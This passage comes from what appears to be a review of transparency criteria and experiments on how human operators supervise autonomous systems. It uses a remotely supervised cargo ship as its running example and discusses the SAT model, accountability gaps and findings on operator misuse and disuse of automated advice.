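| Lyons: intentional | Carries cargo without a crew. Gives way when in doubt. May refuse a helm order that would run the ship aground. |
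| Lyons: task | Avoiding a crossing vessel, step 2 of 4. Cameras degraded. |
| Lyons: analytical | Ranks manoeuvres by clearance, then punctuality, then fuel. |
| Lyons: environment | Heavy rain, visibility one mile. Shallow water to the east. Ten minutes to closest approach. |
| Lyons: teamwork | System: course and speed. Operator: limits and radio calls. The system may turn without approval. |
| Lyons: human state | No input from the operator for 40 minutes. Attention uncertain. |
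| Observability | The ferry marked as detected, with the ship's chosen track drawn behind it. |
| Predictability | Same manoeuvre as in earlier crossings. A countdown before every turn. |
| Directability | Hold course, turn further or stop. Satellite link working. Orders reach the helm in two seconds. |

The SAT lines explain this turn but give little indication of how far to trust the system. Lee's lines help the operator judge that, but they explain little about this turn and would be the same on any rainy night along this coast. She needs both sets if there is a kayak on the new course. The system has not detected one, so its goals, reasons and forecast don't include it. The trial results for small boats are her best reason to check the camera picture herself, and the notes on rain and degraded cameras under Lyons's models give her another.

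Chen and colleagues' guidance for designers lists reliability and likelihood of error under level 3, but their definition of the level mentions only the uncertainty of the agent's projections. A designer who worked from the definition could leave out the trial results and still claim to have covered all three levels.

### Objections to the SAT model

Critics fault the model for this looseness, among other things. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report on nuclear plants, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) acknowledge that SAT had dominated the human-factors literature on transparency for more than five years. They repeat the criticisms that Skraaning, Jamieson and two other co-authors made in 2019: the model has weak conceptual foundations, its content and structure are ambiguous, its claims are overstated, and its early experimental support is unconvincing.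 They add that interfaces based on SAT place the same content at different levels, or at several levels at once. They found such inconsistencies even between interfaces from the laboratory that created the model.

SAT's own documents support the criticism that the model is ambiguous. The 2014 report lists past performance under both level 2 and level 3. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe an experiment with a robotic mule that carries supplies for soldiers. Its level 1 display included the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, although SAT assigns reasoning to level 2. Uncertainty is also hard to assign to a level. The mule's display showed uncertainty about the present by drawing auras around symbols for things the robot had perceived, but SAT's definition ties uncertainty to predictions. On the ship, doubt about whether a radar echo is a boat or a wave would not clearly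 belong to any level.

The borrowing from Endsley is also questionable. Her levels describe what a person knows, whereas the SAT levels describe what an interface presents. An operator can read a forecast without grasping what is about to happen, or anticipate it from the radar picture without any forecast. The parallel is convenient for sorting information, but it does not establish that these three kinds are the right ones or that they are complete. The word "level" also wrongly suggests an order, since Chen and colleagues do not require the levels to build on one another.

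The 2018 extension predates these criticisms, and it introduced a new difficulty by calling the levels "independent" in one place and "interrelated" in another. Both descriptions can be true if designers can display the levels separately while a change in the agent's plan still changes its reasons and forecasts. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) lists performance history only under level 3, which removes one of the overlaps.

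The ambiguity matters little to a designer who uses the model as a checklist, as long as the operator sees the small-boat results, even under the wrong heading. It matters more to a regulator or an experimenter, because two companies could both claim to provide level 2 with quite different displays, and two experiments on "level 2" could be testing different things. The criticism does not support any of the rival sets either. Skraaning and colleagues describe the alternative frameworks as largely untested, and conclude that none of this work yet provides a sufficient technical basis for design.

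### What accountability needs besides

The main purpose of these sets of criteria was usually to help operators trust machines appropriately and work well with them. Accountability was seldom the main purpose, but it does appear in this research. Cha and colleagues cite the military doctrine that human operators must supervise autonomous systems and are responsible for the results, in the sense that they understand the risks and limitations. An operator who must account to a maritime authority needs several things that the sets cover only partly or leave out.

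The operator has to know what the system may do without asking, what it may refuse to do, and whether it is now close to a limit of its authority. Lyons comes closest to covering this, by including the current level of autonomy and the warning about overridden orders. The SAT levels have no item for these limits, although a designer might include some of them among the constraints at level 2.

An operator may not know that a system with authority over the controls exists. Skraaning and colleagues describe MCAS, an automatic function on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Faulty sensor readings activated it before two fatal crashes. Boeing had left it out of the flight crew manual and out of the training for pilots moving to the new model, and pilots had no way to infer from the cockpit what it was doing. All the sets of criteria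 assume that the operator knows the agent exists, so a basic requirement is a complete list of the systems that can move the controls.

The source of the system's instructions also matters. A goal looks the same on the screen whether the operator entered it, the shipowner's scheduling office sent it, or the system adopted it while replanning, as the vehicle in the mud did. Suppose the ship did not slow down for the ferry because the scheduling office had sent an instruction at a quarter past eleven setting a minimum speed of 11 knots. If the display shows only "minimum speed 11 knots", the operator will seem to have chosen it. If the display also showed who gave each instruction and when, she could question the limit that night, and an investigator could later question the right person. None of the sets requires this, although Loi and Spielkamp's account of imperfect delegation suggests that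 conflicting instructions are common.

The sets deal better with what the machine cannot sense, but still incompletely. Lyons wants a robot to report when its sensors are less reliable, for example at high altitude. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) goes further and interprets Lyons's environment model as teaching the operator how the system senses its surroundings. One of the designs in the 2014 SAT report marks places where the agent lacks information it needs, such as the strength of the radio signal. All of these cover gaps that the system can recognise. The system cannot list a kayak it has failed to detect, but it can show how well its sensors cover each part of the sea. On an ordinary chart, an empty patch of water may mean that nothing is there or that the system cannot see there. Shading the poorly covered areas would distinguish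 the two.

Finally, the sets specify what an operator should see, but not what records anyone should keep. Skraaning and colleagues name two requirements for highly automated plants. Comprehensibility means that operators can understand and predict the automation, and traceability means that owners and regulators can find out afterwards how and why it failed. The criteria compared here serve comprehensibility. For traceability, the shipowner would also have to store what was on the operator's screen at ten past two, because investigators could not tell from a log of the system's internal calculations what she could have known. Even a complete record of the displayed reasons would help only if those reasons had actually produced the turn.

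### Building a system from understandable parts

All these sets of criteria specify what to show about a machine whose design is already fixed. Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans*, propose changing the design. They argue that explanations leave the supervisor in a passive role, approving or rejecting outputs she may still be unable to follow. They would replace one comprehensive AI system with many small autonomous agents called primitives, a term they take from Wahde and Virgolin. Each primitive does one limited job that a person can easily understand. The human sets the strategy and priorities and decides when to use each primitive.

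Dettling and colleagues set three criteria for a good primitive. Clarity of purpose means that a person can tell at once what it is for. Process transparency means that they can follow the steps from input to output, though not necessarily the AI mechanism inside. Granularity means that the job is small enough not to become a black box again, but large enough that there aren't too many pieces to manage. For each criterion, Dettling and colleagues supply indicators, such as whether a person can name the inputs the primitive needs, which an assessor rates low, medium or high.

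To find suitable primitives, designers first interview or observe the people who do the work, then break the work down into a hierarchy of goals, tasks and subtasks. They rate the smallest subtasks against the three criteria. If a subtask doesn't score high on all three, they move up a level and rate the larger unit, continuing until they reach one that does. In the paper's railway example, "select the best rerouting strategy" is a poor candidate because it combines several actions and trade-offs. A better one is to identify the trains that a disruption on a given section of track will affect during a given period. The rule is to include every train whose planned route crosses that section during that period, which a dispatcher can check herself.

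On the ship, one primitive might list every vessel that will come within half a mile in the next twenty minutes. Another might calculate the closest distance for a proposed turn, and a third might check the new track against the depth chart. The operator would choose between turning and slowing down, so she would know the reason for the turn because it was her own. This comes close to Bainbridge's demand that a computer decide by methods a person can follow. It is also fairer to hold the operator accountable this way, since she made the choice she must explain.

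Individual primitives can still be opaque. One that reports boats ahead has an obvious purpose and clear inputs, but if it uses a neural network to recognise them, it could fail as the wolf classifier did, by responding to the background. Simple primitives can also interact badly, for example if one slows the ship to keep its distance and another speeds it up to stay on schedule. Dettling and colleagues ask assessors to check for hidden side effects when primitives work together. They have not yet built or tested such a system, but plan to evaluate one later in their project for performance and user acceptance. The approach also reduces the labour that automation saves. An operator who chooses every manoeuvre may manage one ship well, but the shipowner may have bought the system so that one operator could supervise eight.

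## How the criteria are tested, and what experiments with operators found

Every set of transparency criteria rests on the testable prediction that an operator who sees the listed information will supervise the machine better than one who does not. Researchers have tested this mostly in simulators, with students directing drones and, less often, with ship's navigators or nuclear plant crews. Transparency usually helps people accept good advice, but there is weaker evidence that it helps with the operator's main purpose, catching bad advice.

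### The usual experiment

In a typical experiment, people do the same task with displays that differ only in how much they show about the system. In an experiment based on the SAT model, the first display might show the proposed action, the second might add the system's reasons, and the third might add the predicted outcome. If people make better decisions with the third display than with the second, the predicted outcome is the likely cause. In some experiments every participant uses all the displays, in varying order so that practice does not favour the last one. In others, each participant uses only one display, and the researchers compare the groups.

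Some of the system's advice has to be wrong, or participants could score full marks by accepting all of it. Researchers set a fixed error rate, often between 10% and 40%. They usually warn participants that the system is imperfect without telling them the rate.

All 17 experiments in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues increased transparency in this cumulative way. The drawback is that fuller displays differ from sparser ones in both the amount and kind of information. Cumulative designs also cannot test Chen and colleagues' suggestion that an operator short of time can skip the reasons, because no participant sees the forecast without them.

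### What researchers measure

The basic measure is whether the operator correctly accepted or rejected the advice. An operator can err through misuse or disuse, or decide correctly by accepting right advice (a correct acceptance, or "hit") or rejecting wrong advice (a correct rejection). Researchers usually report the share of right advice that people accepted and the share of wrong advice that they rejected.

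Situation awareness is harder to measure. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers stop the simulation, hide the screens and ask questions such as where the ferry is or what the ship will do next, then check the answers against the simulation. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is simpler because operators rate their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an experiment on missions combining helicopters and drones in which transparency improved SAGAT scores but not SART scores. They suggest that SART may measure how confident people are in their awareness.

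Many researchers measure mental workload with a NASA questionnaire, the Task Load Index. Participants rate six things from 0 to 100: mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and their own performance. They then say which item in each of the fifteen possible pairs contributed more to their workload, and these choices determine each item's weight in the final score. Some researchers also track eye movements or add a second task, on which participants should do worse if the first takes up too much of their attention.

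Researchers measure response time to see whether the extra information slows people down, though some count only the time taken for correct decisions. Trust ratings come from questionnaires with statements such as "I trust the Recommender". These ratings are a poor substitute for watching what people do, because someone may say she trusts a system and still override it.

### How accuracy and misuse can rise together

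In a hypothetical trial, the ship's system proposes 100 manoeuvres, 75 of them right and 25 wrong, and the operator must approve or reject each one. She works through them once with a plain display and once with a display that also shows the system's reasons.

| Outcome | Plain display | Display with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposal accepted (correct acceptance) | 60 | 71 |
| Right proposal rejected (disuse) | 15 | 4 |
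| Wrong proposal rejected (correct rejection) | 17 | 15 |
| Wrong proposal accepted (misuse) | 8 | 10 |
| Correct decisions in total | 77 | 86 |

Her overall accuracy rises from 77 to 86 per cent, but she accepts ten wrong manoeuvres instead of eight. The reasons make her more willing to agree, which raises her accuracy because most of the proposals are right.

Whether the new display is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is. With it, the operator wrongly rejected eleven fewer manoeuvres but wrongly accepted two more. If a wrong acceptance is more than five and a half times as bad as a wrong rejection, the display did more harm than good. A wrong acceptance may cause a collision, while a wrong rejection may delay the ship by a few minutes.

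Some researchers separate the two effects with signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions under uncertainty. Let *H* be the share of right advice that the operator accepts and *F* the share of wrong advice that she accepts. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Then:

- sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), measures how well she tells right advice from wrong;
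- bias, *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], measures her leaning, with negative values for a tendency to agree.

With the plain display, *H* is 0.80 and *F* is 0.32, so *d′* is 1.31 and *c* is −0.19. With the reasons, *H* is about 0.95 and *F* is 0.40, so *d′* rises to 1.87 and *c* falls to −0.68. She is better at telling good advice from bad but also more inclined to agree. When the advice is wrong, the second change outweighs the first, so she accepts wrong advice more often than she did with the plain display.

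As a system becomes more reliable, overall accuracy becomes a worse measure of how well operators catch its errors. If the system is right 95 times in 100, an operator who accepts every output without checking it will score 95 per cent and miss every error.

### Advice on drones and convoys

In Mercado, Rupp and colleagues' *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intent or intelligence reports, made the agent's recommendation wrong. With more transparency, participants accepted more of the right plans and rejected more of the wrong ones. They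 also rated the agent higher on trust and usability, and neither their workload nor their response time rose.

This is one of the clearest results in favour of transparency, because misuse and disuse both fell. But it rests on few errors, since each participant saw only three wrong plans per display. The errors may also have been a kind that transparency makes easy to catch, because an operator who knows the commander's intent can see when it is missing from the agent's reasons.

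Showing operators an agent's reasons can also make their supervision worse. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) ran two experiments in which participants supervised a convoy of one crewed vehicle, one uncrewed ground vehicle and one aerial vehicle. An agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes when icons on a map indicated possible trouble ahead. Some participants had more access to its reasoning than others. The researchers studied complacency, such as accepting a wrong route suggestion.

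In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but not about the alternative. Seeing the agent's reasoning made them less complacent. But when the agent also gave ambiguous information, complacency returned, performance fell and trust matched the agent's reliability less well. In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and seeing the agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency. The ambiguous information again seemed to encourage complacency, and participants decided faster and performed worse. Differences between individuals also mattered more than in the first experiment.

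A likely explanation is that the agent's reasons matter most to people who cannot check its advice in another way. Participants who could compare the two routes on the map had less to learn from RoboLeader. Similarly, a shore operator with her own radar picture needs the system's reasons less than one who has only the system's display. Wright and colleagues suggest that giving operators more information about their surroundings may reduce the harm from ambiguous reasons.

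### When the advice is usually right

Operators tend to check a system less when it is reliable. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether transparency can offset this. Their 193 participants, mostly students, each completed 120 missions. In each mission, they chose between two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicles. A decision aid, the Recommender, gave accurate information in 65 per cent of missions for some participants and 90 per cent for others.

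Both displays showed the aid's final score for each vehicle on each criterion, and the more detailed one also showed how the aid had reached it. If a thunderstorm on the route should have added 14 minutes to the journey and the aid had added only 10, participants using the more detailed display could see the wrong number and compare it with the map, while those using the less detailed display saw only the resulting total.

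Participants had to decide whether the aid's information was accurate and whether to follow its plan. The plan could still be right when the information was inaccurate, because some errors were too small to change which vehicle was better. Gegoff and colleagues counted an acceptance as a hit only if the participant had judged both correctly. By this standard, participants scored 94 per cent with the fuller display and 88 per cent with the other. With the fuller display, they also made correct decisions faster, in 13.5 seconds on average instead of 18, and reported slightly less workload.

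With the less detailed display, the hit rate was lower for the unreliable aid than for the reliable one, but with the fuller display this difference almost disappeared. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency protected participants from disusing an unreliable aid. Their strict measure makes this less certain, because a participant who accepted the right plan but misjudged the information did not score a hit. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from spotting harmless errors.

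Transparency did not reduce misuse. Participants with the reliable aid rejected 65 per cent of the wrong plans with the fuller display and 67 per cent with the less detailed one. Those with the unreliable aid and the fuller display rejected 76 per cent. Gegoff and colleagues think that people who had learned to rely on the aid stopped examining the extra information closely. They could not rule out that participants looked at it but did not understand it, and they recommend using eye tracking to find out.

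The difference between 76 and 65 per cent is uncertain because the 90 per cent reliable aid gave inaccurate information in only 12 of the 120 missions, and not all of those led to a wrong plan. The test for whether reliability had different effects under the two displays also found no significant difference in correct rejections. The safest conclusion is that the fuller display did not help with the reliable aid; the evidence is too weak to say that it made misuse worse. The failure to help is still a concern for the shore operator, whose system is presumably right much more than 90 per cent of the time.

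*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students each completed 100 missions with a sparse display and 100 with a full one, using an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. With the full display, they accepted more of the right advice but rejected no more of the wrong advice. They were better at telling right advice from wrong, but also more inclined to agree with the aid. Speed, workload, trust and usability all improved. The paper also cites a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues, in which participants given greater transparency rejected less of the wrong advice and were worse at telling right advice from wrong.

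### Confidence ratings

The SAT model's third level includes uncertainty, so a natural addition to a display is the system's confidence in its own advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also tested this. Half of the participants saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they were told meant 90 and 60 per cent. The ratings did not improve accuracy. Participants accepted less of the advice that came with lower confidence, so on those missions they caught more errors but also rejected more good advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

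An earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter, of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, had found that showing the system's confidence helped. The 2024 paper points out that the two studies differed in how often low-confidence advice was right. In the pilots' case it was right only 25 per cent of the time, so they could do well simply by rejecting it. If such advice is right 60 per cent of the time, someone who rejects all of it will be wrong more often than right.

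This calculation changes when one error is worse than the other. Suppose again that accepting a wrong manoeuvre is five and a half times as bad as rejecting a right one, and let *p* be the chance that the advice is right. Accepting has an expected loss of 5.5 × (1 − *p*) and rejecting has an expected loss of *p*, so accepting is better only if *p* is above 5.5/6.5, or about 85 per cent. An operator with these priorities should reject advice that is 60 per cent likely to be right, unless she has time to check it. An experiment that scores both errors equally would count many of her rejections as mistakes.

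Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, studied a task much like the shore operator's. Students steered a simulated ship away from an approaching one, while an aid called Caskade advised them to turn left, turn right or stay on course. The researchers had taught them the rule that a ship in this position should normally turn right and pass behind the other vessel, but sometimes a left turn was better.

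In the first experiment, 72 students were told in the instructions that Caskade considered the collision rules as well as the safety and efficiency of each turn. When it correctly recommended a left turn, against the usual rule, they complied 61 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent in an earlier study with a version of Caskade that ignored the rules. They followed wrong advice 68 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent in the earlier study. People apparently found it easier to accept a departure from the rule when they knew that the aid had considered the rule.

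This comparison cannot show that the explanation caused the change, because the experiment had no control group of its own and Caskade's algorithm had changed along with the instructions. The paper is also inconsistent about safety. Its abstract and the discussion of the first experiment report better performance, but according to the general discussion, the distances between the ships were equivalent to those in the earlier study and the hypothesis of better performance was not confirmed.

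In the second experiment, which had a proper control group, all 56 students received the explanation, and half also saw Caskade's confidence in each recommendation. The confidence ratings made no significant difference to compliance, safety or trust. Students who saw the ratings accepted 61 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 51 per cent for those who didn't, but with so few participants a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

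The ratings may explain part of this failure, because they varied much less than Caskade's reliability did. On the easiest problems, Caskade was always right but displayed a confidence of 75 to 80 per cent. On the hardest, it was right only about 59 per cent of the time but displayed 65 to 69 per cent. Participants still learned something about the difficulty, probably from the feedback after each problem, and complied less on hard problems whether or not they saw the ratings.

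Pharmer and colleagues also compared participants' trust ratings with their compliance. In the first experiment the correlation was 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in compliance. The correlations in the second experiment were higher, at 0.59 and 0.67, but still left more than half of the variation unexplained. A display that raises trust ratings may therefore change behaviour very little.

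### Nuclear crews and ship's navigators

Students choosing between imaginary drones differ greatly from professionals who know their plant or stretch of coast. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2021) reports three experiments with licensed nuclear operating crews in a simulator of a complete power plant. The first two concerned automation of individual components, such as controllers and protection systems. In the more transparent versions, the operators' usual displays showed automatic activity next to the components. Operators also had special displays for monitoring controllers and programs in detail, and received spoken and visual reports.

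According to van de Merwe and colleagues' review, the crews responded faster to disturbances, noticed more deviations in the process and completed more of the steps in tasks such as starting up a system. They also found the work less complex. In the second experiment, their self-rated situation awareness improved when spoken reports explained what equipment had failed and why, but not when the reports left out the cause. This supports the SAT model's separation of actions from reasons.

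In the third experiment, an automatic agent started up the whole plant from cold while the operators supervised. Some had to infer its actions from the plant's readings. Others also had separate displays of its current step, its alerts, its past and present activities and what it would do next. These displays were close to what would be recommended under SAT, but they did not change situation awareness, workload or success in reaching the plant's goals. Operators who had them also noticed fewer deviations and checked less of the system's information.

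Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators may have struggled to watch the plant and the agent at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. Similarly, if the system's explanation appeared on a second screen, a shore operator might miss the kayak on the first screen while she read why the ship had turned.

The most direct evidence about ships comes from *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance* (2024), by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues. They showed 34 navigators 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, handled by an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The displays had four levels of transparency, which varied what the navigators saw of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. In the doctoral thesis that includes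 the experiment, van de Merwe describes observing and interviewing 11 navigators and then developing the displays in workshops with five.

More transparency improved situation awareness without increasing mental workload. Complex traffic generally made situations harder to understand, but transparency removed this effect on the second level of awareness, which is understanding what events mean. Navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning, and the researchers advise caution where time is short. With ten minutes before the closest approach to a ferry, the shore operator probably has time for the extra reading, but with two minutes she may not.

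These navigators interpreted what the system was doing but did not have to stop it, so the results do not show how many dangerous manoeuvres they would have caught. Better understanding should help an operator intervene, but another maritime study gives some reason for doubt. Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, found that participants preferred the layers of information that helped them anticipate what would happen next. However, the layers did not improve all levels of situation awareness, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decision-making, which may lead an operator to let a dangerous manoeuvre happen despite understanding it.

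### The review and the meta-analysis

Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed research published between 2000 and the start of 2021. Their search returned 1,714 articles, of which 17 met the inclusion criteria. Nine of the 17 experiments concerned the military, eight used the SAT model, and twelve used people without expertise in the work they were simulating. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. The review found no experiment on Johnson and Bradshaw's criteria of observability, predictability and directability.

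Van de Merwe and colleagues grouped the experiments by what the participants had to do:

| The operator's task | Experiments | What more transparency did |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject proposals | 6 | Usually more correct decisions, with no change in workload; mixed effects on response time |
| Supervise and intervene when needed | 5 | Often better awareness and performance with less workload, but not in the nuclear plant's third experiment |
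| Monitor only | 6 | No clear pattern; performance seldom measured |

The shore operator belongs in the second group, because her ship turns without waiting for her approval. The results for this group are moderately encouraging, but five studies are a small basis for a general rule. In one of the successes, by Chen, Campbell and colleagues (not the group behind SAT), a drone told operators what it could and could not manage, with messages such as "Please control my altitude and speed, I can follow my flight path". Operators who received these messages reported better awareness and a lower workload. This supports Lyons's proposal that a machine should show how it and its operator divide the work.

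Across all three groups, only two studies found that transparency increased workload. This weakens the common objection that more information will overwhelm operators, at least for displays of the size researchers have tried. The benefits to situation awareness were less consistent, and only nine of the experiments measured it. Airline pilots assessing an automatic planner's choice of alternative airport checked its plans less when it was more transparent. This could be good or bad for oversight, because the pilots may have needed to check less when they could see the planner's reasons, or they may have been too easily satisfied.

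The review could only compare directions of effect, because some of the studies gave too little statistical detail to combine. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) tried to combine results in *Meta-analysis qualifying and quantifying the benefits of automation transparency*. By convention, a medium effect is a difference of about half a standard deviation between two conditions, and a large effect is about 0.8. According to the summary in Pharmer and colleagues' introduction, the meta-analysis found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, improved situation awareness, and made people depend more on the automation.

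Later in the same paper, Pharmer and colleagues describe the benefit for accuracy as "small to medium" and the effect on compliance as medium to large. Wickens co-wrote both papers, but the two descriptions do not match, so their account leaves the size of the average benefit uncertain. Greater dependence is also a mixed result, because an average across right and wrong advice may hide a rise in misuse.

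### Why the results conflict

Experiments on "high transparency" often test different things, and the SAT model's loose definitions make this inconsistency worse. Gegoff and colleagues compared a display that already showed some of the aid's reasoning with one that showed more. The 2024 experiment with 131 students compared a nearly bare display with a full one. An operator has more to gain from added information when she starts with almost none than when she already has most of what she needs.

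The form of the information also matters. Guznov, Lyons and colleagues found that more transparency raised the workload of participants supervising a robot in a maze, and attributed this to the amount of text. Gegoff and colleagues found lower workload and faster decisions with icons and bar graphs, and suggest that the format explains the difference. Wording may matter too, since *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* (Daronnat, 2022) reports that descriptive explanations had a better effect on participants than prescriptive ones. An operator can check a description such as "ferry crossing from starboard, four miles" against her radar, but she can't do that with an instruction such as "turn to starboard".

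It also matters whether the operator can detect the error from what she sees. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, the map showed the correct effect of every storm, so a careful participant could find any mistake by comparing numbers. But if a system fails to detect a kayak, nothing in its reasons or forecast would reveal the error. Experiments that plant their errors in the visible calculation therefore cannot show how well a display protects against errors of this kind.

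Chance affects correct rejections more than correct acceptances, because wrong advice is rarer. In Pharmer and colleagues' first experiment, each student saw only four wrong recommendations to turn. The results for misuse are therefore less precise than those for disuse, although misuse matters more for safety.

These experiments probably overstate the benefits of transparency because laboratory conditions differ from those in a control room. Pharmer and colleagues' sessions lasted about 45 minutes, and Gegoff and colleagues' lasted two and a half hours. Participants made decisions throughout and learned after each one whether they had been right. A shore operator may go for months without a serious error and rarely finds out whether a turn she allowed was the best one. Bainbridge's problem of keeping watch when almost nothing happens hardly arises in these experiments. The nuclear and maritime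 studies are more realistic because they used professionals, but those participants also worked in simulations where they could expect something to happen.

### Can operators explain afterwards what happened?

An accountable operator must also be able to give an account of the episode later. None of the results described here come from asking operators for such an account after the task. Van de Merwe and colleagues list no such measure for their 17 experiments. SAGAT comes close, but its questions are about what is happening at the moment of the pause and what will happen next.

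The nearest substitute is Gegoff and colleagues' requirement that participants judge the aid's information as well as its plan. This excludes some lucky decisions, such as accepting the right vehicle without noticing that the aid had left out a storm. Gegoff and colleagues treat it as evidence that people understood why they were accepting the advice. But participants only had to choose between "accurate" and "inaccurate", without saying what was wrong, and they could still see the display when they answered.

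A direct test would be easy to add to a maritime simulation. The morning after the exercise, researchers could ask the operators why the ship turned at ten past two, what other manoeuvres the system had considered, who had set the minimum speed and what they had known at the time, then compare their answers with the simulator's log and screen recordings. Some operators should have supervised a turn that was right for the wrong reason, because accepting such a turn would earn full marks on the usual measures. The researchers could also compare operators who may consult the log with those who must rely on memory, since operators would normally have the log in a real inquiry.

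## When to give the information, and how much

Suppose the shipowner gives the shore operator eight ships instead of one. If each ship makes one manoeuvre every ten minutes, and she needs 90 seconds to read the reasons for each, she will have twelve minutes of reading every ten minutes. Miller describes the general problem as a dilemma. People delegate a task to save attention, but following everything the machine does, and why, uses that attention up again, often when they have least to spare. Sometimes the information cannot get through, for example when an enemy is jamming the radio.

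In the display experiments, more transparency seldom raised workload, which seems to contradict this. But Miller points out that researchers have rarely measured workload when operators were overloaded and time was critical, and have often used coarse questionnaires.

### Moving the information to a quieter time

Miller's answer is displaced transparency. He went through the items in the SAT model and argued that an operator can learn many of them before or after the action. She and the system can agree on the system's goals and plan before the task starts, and she can learn in a debriefing why the system acted as it did.

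His example is a military reconnaissance mission, for which the supervisor and her subordinate agree on a timeline:

| Time from the start | Agreed plan |
|---|---|
| 0:00 to 1:00 | Travel to the search area |
| 1:00 to 2:00 | Search for a target |
| At 2:00 | Choose the next step by whether the search found a target |
| After 2:00 | Monitor the target for an hour, or travel to the exit point if there is none |

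Forty-five minutes into the mission, the supervisor has received no messages, but she still knows something at every SAT level. She knows that the vehicle is on its way to the search area and roughly where it is along the route (level 1), that it is going there to search (level 2), and that it will start searching in fifteen minutes (level 3).

The plan also makes messages shorter. If the vehicle reports a target at 1:30, the supervisor knows what it will do at 2:00. If it reports after 2:00 only that it is monitoring, she can infer that it found a target. If a fuel leak then makes further monitoring impossible, the vehicle only has to report the leak, because she already knows roughly where the vehicle is, how far it must travel to get home and which part of the mission it must abandon.

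Miller concedes that all of this knowledge can be wrong if there is no further communication. If the vehicle turned back after twenty minutes, the supervisor would still picture it approaching the search area, and the plan would make her confident in a false picture. To prevent this, the vehicle would have to report:

- any departure from the planned position or time that exceeds an agreed margin;
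- any change of goal, and the outcome of any choice that the plan left open;
- the loss of anything the plan depends on, such as fuel or a sensor;
- at regular intervals, that it is still on plan, because silence could also mean that the radio has failed.

Where contact is likely to fail, the supervisor can also set beforehand what the vehicle will do if contact is lost, such as returning home after ten minutes. But the vehicle cannot report a departure from the plan that it has not detected. If its navigation drifts, it will keep reporting that it is on plan, so the supervisor needs an independent check on its position.

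The shore operator would have to decide which departures the system should message her about. The turn at ten past two takes the ship off its track, but it may follow a rule she approved before the voyage, such as turning to starboard for any crossing vessel that would otherwise pass within half a mile. She might ask for a message only when the system cannot keep to its rules. If that happened once in ten manoeuvres, she would spend an average of 72 seconds in every ten minutes reading messages from her eight ships.

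Research on human teams supports the idea that preparation reduces the need to talk. Entin and Serfaty (1999) trained teams to change how they coordinated under stress. Members learned to use a shared understanding of the task to anticipate what the others needed, instead of asking each other for information. The trained teams performed better than before the training and better than a control group. This is only indirect evidence about machines, which lack the professional background that human teammates share.

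There is also good evidence for debriefing from studies of human teams. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples, totalling 2,136 participants, and found that debriefs improved effectiveness by about 25 per cent on average. Miller explains this using Kambhampati and colleagues' view of explanation as a way to reconcile two people's different models of a situation. People usually ask for an explanation when they notice a difference, so they may not ask if they wrongly assume they agree. Miller also warns that group discussion can lead to groupthink, or make a team accept departures from safe practice as normal.

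A debriefing can help the operator set better limits for the next voyage, but it cannot replace information that reaches her in time to override an action.

### Letting the operator choose

Operators still need some information during the task, and one way to limit it is to let them ask for what they need. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested this with a task like Gegoff and colleagues'. Students chose between two uncrewed vehicles with help from an aid that recommended the wrong one in 20 per cent of missions. A brief display showed how much weight the aid gave to travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. A fuller display also showed the aid's calculations and which vehicle it rated better on each criterion. The researchers expected that people who asked for the fuller display would read it more carefully and so use the aid's advice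 more accurately.

In the first experiment, 73 students completed 100 missions with an assigned display and 50 in which they chose the display after a six-second preview. They chose the fuller display 39 per cent of the time, mostly for missions they had rated as harder. Twelve students never chose it and four always did. Students were no better at telling right advice from wrong when they could choose than with either assigned display, and they reported a higher workload. In the second experiment, 88 students started each choice mission with the brief display and could click for more at any time. They did so in 43 per cent of missions, again with no gain in accuracy.

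These results do not rule out a benefit from choice. The assigned fuller display did not significantly improve students' ability to tell right advice from wrong in either experiment, so choice may have had little benefit to add to. When Tatasciore and colleagues combined their results with four earlier experiments, the fuller display did improve this ability on average, but only because people accepted more of the right advice, not because they rejected more of the wrong advice. The researchers also could not tell whether the fuller display helped in the missions for which students chose it, since those were probably harder to begin with.

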